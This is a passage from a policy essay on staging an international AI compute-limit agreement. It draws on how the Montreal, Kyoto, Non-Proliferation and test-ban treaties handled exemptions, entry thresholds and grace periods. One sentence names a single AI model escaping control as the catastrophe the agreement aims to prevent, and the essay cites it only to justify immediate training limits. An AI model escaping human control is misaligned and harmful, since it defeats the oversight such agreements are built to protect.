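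The country whose developer has 20,000 chips would be difficult to bargain with. In the second stage, the country can let the developer train with up to 6 × 10^25 FLOP if it stays out of the agreement, but only 10^25 if it joins. The exemption is therefore a reason to stay out, and the country will probably ask for a higher limit or generous access to other members' data centres before it signs. The members also have to watch chip exports. If the developer acquired 200,000 chips, it could train with 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the United States and China would have to raise their own limit or let it overtake them.

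The first stage is the most fragile. If China has not joined after a year and its leading company has doubled its chips to 600,000, that company can train with 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP, almost twice the American developers' limit. Under the drafters' rule, the American developers would then have to raise their limit. Developers who go first therefore need to know before they sign whether their limit will rise, lapse or stay in force if no government follows them.

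## What environmental and nuclear treaties show about staged obligations

An agreement that begins with a few developers or states needs some way to bind the rest later. Governments have tried several approaches in other fields. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases set no targets for them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons with no stated end date. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would bind all its members at once, but only after 44 specified countries have ratified it.

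### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They destroy the high-altitude ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed to study the problem but accepted no limits. Two years later, in Montreal, they agreed to cut. The original text, in UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), limits both a country's production and its consumption, which it defines as

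consumption = production + imports − exports

The Montreal Protocol required each country to hold its use of CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it by 20 per cent from July 1993 and by half from July 1998. Imports counted as use, so a country could not meet its limit by closing its factories and importing the gases. Because 1986 was already over when the negotiators met, no country could get a larger allowance by using more. The main exception let countries count factories already under construction towards their 1986 level, which suited the Soviet Union.

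The Montreal Protocol was to take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it and together accounted for two-thirds of estimated 1986 world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. A country could therefore block it alone only if it accounted for more than a third of that consumption. The United States, the largest user, accounted for somewhat less, so it could not have blocked the treaty alone, though it could have done so together with Japan. The Protocol took effect on time. Countries that joined later had to accept every limit then in force immediately, so an industrialised country could not get easier terms by waiting.

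A developing country could delay each step by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms per head a year. It had to stay below that figure during the delay, so it still faced a limit while it was exempt from the cuts. The limit was generous, and China never came close to it. With about 1.2 billion people in the mid-1990s, China could have used 360,000 tonnes a year, roughly a third of world use in 1986.

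Extra time alone did not persuade China or India to join. In 1990 the parties created a fund, paid for by the industrialised members, to cover the extra cost of switching to other substances. It began with $160 million for three years and would get up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China did so in 1991 and India in 1992. The amended text, *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), also makes developing countries' duties conditional on this help and sets a procedure for deciding whether the condition has been met. A developing country that has taken all practicable steps but cannot comply because the promised help fell short can notify the other parties. They may not start proceedings against it until they have met to decide what to do.

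The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that did not join. Members could not import CFCs from non-members from 1990, or export CFCs to them from 1993. Members also agreed to draw up a list of products containing CFCs, and any member that did not object to the list had to stop importing those products from non-members. Members could still trade with a non-member if a meeting of the members found that it fully complied with the Protocol's limits. A country that joined the Protocol but refused a later amendment counted as a non-member for the gases that the amendment covered.

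The parties could also tighten the limits on listed gases by vote. If they failed to reach consensus, they needed a two-thirds majority that represented at least half of the parties' total consumption. The decision bound all parties, including those that had voted against it, six months after notification. In 1990 they dropped the consumption test and instead required majorities among both the developing and the industrialised members. To control a new gas, they needed an amendment that each country had to ratify.

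The parties used these votes to speed up the phase-out greatly. The table gives the CFC timetables, with the dates for developing countries taken from *The Montreal Protocol* (Giri, 2013).

| Countries | Freeze | Cuts | End of use, with small exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrialised, 1987 text | July 1989 | 20% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 | None set |
| Industrialised, after the parties tightened it | July 1989 | 75% from January 1994 | January 1996 |
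| Developing, with the grace period | July 1999 | 50% from January 2005, 85% from January 2007 | January 2010 |

The two groups' freeze dates are ten years apart, but their final dates are fourteen years apart, because the industrialised countries moved their final date earlier and the other group's did not change.

During the grace period, CFC production in developing countries rose well into the 1990s, mostly in China and India, while it collapsed elsewhere. Some of this growth was intended, since these countries still needed the gases and the old producers were closing. The rules may have added to it, because a developing country's later cuts started from its average use in 1995 to 1997, capped at 0.3 kilograms per head. Using more in those years therefore raised its later allowance, up to that cap.

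Production then fell roughly as planned. China closed nearly all its CFC plants in 2007 and India followed in 2008, both ahead of the deadline. The worst known breach came later. Atmospheric scientists found that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012 and traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories had apparently been making it illegally. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Scientists could detect the breach because the gas spreads through the air and stations thousands of kilometres away can measure it.

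The parties used staged timetables again in the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs replaced CFCs and do not deplete the ozone layer, but they warm the climate.

| Countries | Years that set the baseline | First limit | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most industrialised countries | 2011–2013 | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% cut in 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–2022 | Freeze in 2024 | 80% cut in 2045 |
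| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | 2024–2026 | Freeze in 2028 | 85% cut in 2047 |

Russia and four other former Soviet republics were allowed to start slightly more slowly than the other industrialised countries, but their last step is the same. Every group has dates, but the baselines for developing countries are again based on years that were still in the future when the parties agreed on them.

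### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

These rules explain only part of the result, because the problem was also unusually manageable. Fewer than two dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, was developing substitutes and could expect to sell them once everyone had to switch. American officials also estimated in the late 1980s that, by preventing skin cancer and other damage, cutting CFCs would save the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country acted. In the payoff tables for AI developers, this corresponds to a case where cutting alone is better than not cutting, so the United States needed no assurance that its rivals would cut too.

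Methyl bromide, a pesticide covered by the same treaty, suggests that the treaty's rules worked much more slowly where substitutes were poor. It had the same trade rules and the same fund, and industrialised countries were to stop using it in 2005 except for uses the parties agreed were critical. But strawberry and tomato growers had no equally good replacement. The American government requested and received exemptions for 2005 totalling more than a third of the country's 1991 level, and exemptions continued for another decade.

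China and India had little reason to pay for new refrigerants while the old ones were cheap, and they joined the Montreal Protocol only after other countries offered money through a fund. The available substitutes probably explain most of the speed of the phase-out, while the fund and the trade ban better explain why countries joined.

### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set industrialised countries emissions targets for 2008 to 2012 that averaged about 5 per cent below 1990 levels. It set none for developing countries, because governments had agreed in Berlin two years earlier that the negotiations would give those countries no new commitments.

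Five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) opposed any agreement that limited industrialised countries' emissions unless it also set scheduled limits for developing countries "within the same compliance period". Senators adopted the resolution by 95 votes to 0, according to the US Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997). They expected developing countries' emissions to pass those of the United States and other rich countries as early as 2015. In October, President Clinton promised to accept no binding duties in Kyoto unless "key developing nations meaningfully participate", as quoted in a resolution in the Wisconsin Legislature. His government signed the Protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

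The Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* attributes the US failure to ratify the Kyoto Protocol to the treaty's conflict with the resolution. That explanation is plausible but too simple, because the resolution also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. Senators who would have accepted a treaty with Chinese targets could therefore vote for the same text as senators who wanted no treaty at all. Some of them objected to the exemption for developing countries itself, while others probably used it as an excuse.

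The American refusal also gave Russia a veto over the Kyoto Protocol. To take effect, the Protocol needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries that together accounted for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36 per cent and Russia for 17. Russia could not have blocked the treaty if the United States had joined as expected. Without the United States, the remaining industrialised countries accounted for 64 per cent, which would fall to 47 if Russia stayed out too. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry to the World Trade Organization, and the Protocol took effect in 2005.

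China's carbon dioxide emissions nearly tripled between 1997 and 2012, and developing countries' combined emissions passed those of industrialised countries several years before 2015. The countries with targets met them as a group, helped by the collapse of heavy industry in Eastern Europe after 1990, but world emissions kept rising. The exemption caused only part of that growth, because China was industrialising fast and any target it accepted in 1997 would probably have been loose.

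A more avoidable fault of the Kyoto exemption was that it had no end date and no threshold above which a country would lose it. It depended on a list of countries from 1992, so South Korea and Mexico still had no targets, even though both had joined the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, before the Kyoto conference. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a developing country lost its delay if it used too much of the controlled chemicals.

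Exempt countries gained something from joining, because industrialised countries could pay for emission cuts there and count them toward their own targets. Some refrigerant factories earned so much from these payments for destroying a by-product that they apparently made more refrigerant to have more of the by-product to destroy.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 ended the exemption by requiring every country to submit a plan of its own choosing. Even this requirement is hard to enforce. Finke notes that by September 2025 only 57 of 194 parties had submitted the plans due in February.

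### Two classes of state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 defines a nuclear-weapon state as a country that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons on joining and accepts inspections. The five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline.

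The fixed date kept new countries out of the privileged class. India exploded its first device in 1974 but could still join only as a country without nuclear weapons. The limit on countries without nuclear weapons has held fairly well. Finke counts 190 parties and names India, Pakistan and Israel as the countries that never signed. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, though many members do not recognise the withdrawal. Members could get help with civilian nuclear power, and each also benefited from its neighbours' restraint. In 2008, however, the main supplier countries allowed nuclear trade with India, which had built weapons outside the treaty, and this made membership look less valuable.

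The Non-Proliferation Treaty's duty on the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to pursue disarmament has had less effect. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,200 now. Most of the reduction came when the Cold War ended, much of it through separate treaties between Washington and Moscow that set numerical limits and deadlines. Kommersant's *Чего с них ДЗЯть-то* (2026) describes an expert report that lists growth as expected or possible in the arsenals of all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel. Because the disarmament duty has no deadline, nobody can identify a date on which the five broke it.

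States without nuclear weapons once had some leverage, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty initially ran for only 25 years. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely, partly in return for a promise to finish negotiating a complete test ban by 1996. Negotiators finished the test ban, but it is still not in force. Kommersant reports that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference failed this spring. It also reports that 101 countries have signed a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, and that none of the nine nuclear-armed states planned to attend that treaty's first review conference, due to open on 30 November.

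### The test ban that 44 states must ratify

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, however small, unlike the threshold treaty of 1974, which banned only tests above a set size. It takes effect 180 days after the last of 44 listed countries ratifies it. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that these were the members of the negotiating conference with nuclear power or research reactors. The rule was meant to ensure that no country capable of building a bomb stayed outside the treaty.

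Thirty years later, 179 countries have ratified the treaty, but nine of the 44 are not among them. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but never ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea did not sign. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 to match the American position.

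The arithmetic of such a rule is unfavourable even if every country is well disposed. If n countries must all ratify and each does so with independent probability r, the treaty starts with probability

P = r^n

If each of the 44 countries whose ratification is required has an independent 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them do is about 10 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it is still only 64 per cent. Real countries' decisions are not independent, because they watch each other and bargain. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* reports that Egypt considers it unviable to call for the treaty's entry into force unless every country joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the nuclear powers fulfil their duty to disarm. The lack of a disarmament deadline in the Non-Proliferation Treaty has thus become a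 reason to hold up the test ban.

A looser rule for bringing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty into force would have helped only partly. If ratification by 35 of the 44 required states had been enough, the treaty could now be in force, but it would still not bind the United States, Russia or China. Its members would have the right to request on-site inspections of one another. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's preparatory organisation, says in an interview by Черненко, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, that this right takes effect only when the treaty enters into force. The organisation has built more than 90 per cent of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, 32 of them in Russia, and already shares the data.

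Countries have also mostly stopped testing without the treaty in force. The Korea Times reports fewer than 12 tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. The Soviet and American moratoria are older than the treaty, so it explains only part of this restraint, but its monitoring makes a secret test risky. The restraint is less secure than a legal duty, and the United States and Russia both threatened late last year to resume testing. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) quotes Russia's envoy in Vienna as saying in November that it would be "too optimistic" to rule out new tests.

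| Treaty | End date for the exemption | What joining brought | Could one state block the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Yes, 2010 for CFCs | Trade with members, and money for developing countries | Only with over a third of world consumption |
| Kyoto Protocol | None | Paid projects for countries without targets | Russia could, once the United States had refused |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | None for the five armed states | Civilian nuclear help and neighbours' restraint | Yes: the United States, Britain or the Soviet Union |
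| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | No state is exempt | Monitoring data, which signatories get already | Yes, any of the 44 |

### Grace periods for AI

A ten-year delay suited CFCs because refrigerators lasted a long time and factories took years to convert. If an AI company brings out a new model every six months, ten years covers twenty generations. Suppose that the best developer in an exempt country can afford a hundredth of the training compute that a dangerous model needs today (an invented figure). If methods improve threefold a year and its computing power doubles, its position improves sixfold a year, and it closes the gap in

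ln 100 / ln 6 ≈ 2.6 years

A ten-year grace period would leave its recipient free to train dangerous models for more than seven years. Finke describes ozone depletion as slow and roughly linear, and AI development as fast and exponential. He recommends a fixed period of five years, with a possible two-year extension, and because of this difference he would have limits in force from the start.

The damage from CFCs depended on the total emitted, so the world could tolerate some extra emissions from exempt countries while that total fell. But a single AI model that escaped control could cause the catastrophe that an AI agreement exists to prevent. The agreement should therefore delay the expensive duties, not the strict limit on training. A country with no frontier developers could accept the ban on large training runs immediately and have two years to set up a chip register and train inspectors.

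If a country insists on delaying the limit itself, a compromise modelled on Montreal's ceiling of 0.3 kilograms could let exempt developers continue up to a lower limit until a fixed date. The parties should base any allowance on computing power installed before the talks began. Basing it on a future year, as Montreal and Kigali did for developing countries, would give governments a reason to buy chips until then.

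The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members would adapt quite well to AI chips, which members could withhold from outsiders, though this would put less pressure on China. Members could also copy the protocol's exception for outsiders that observe its limits. A government that cannot sign for domestic reasons could then keep its chip supply by admitting inspectors.

Substitutes are a harder problem. Most customers would lose little from a cap, since a bank that cannot get the newest model can usually manage with last year's. But a government that fears military inferiority would not accept last year's model if its rival might secretly have a better one. It is also unclear whether slowing down alone would be worthwhile, as cutting CFCs was for the United States. Less CFC gas reached the ozone layer when one country stopped using it, but if one AI developer stops, another may build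 the same dangerous model a few months later. The American reasoning on CFCs applies to AI only if a developer's own models are a large part of the danger, or if stopping gives others time to find safeguards.

Montreal's participation rule, based on share of activity, seems better than requiring a long list of countries to join, but the share has to be high enough. Suppose the United States had 70 per cent of the world's frontier computing power, China 20 and everyone else 10. A two-thirds rule would let the agreement start without China, the outcome American opponents of a limit fear most. A threshold above 80 per cent would require both countries. Each would have a veto, as it does in practice anyway, but no other country would. An agreement could also begin inspections before the limits take effect, as the test-ban organisation did with monitoring, if national laws already let inspectors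 into data centres.

If the leading countries or companies got to keep something that others had to forgo, such as the strongest existing models or the right to run an international project, the others would probably accept this more readily if it had an end date. The non-nuclear states accepted an undated promise, and their best chance to insist on a date was in 1995, before they agreed to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent.
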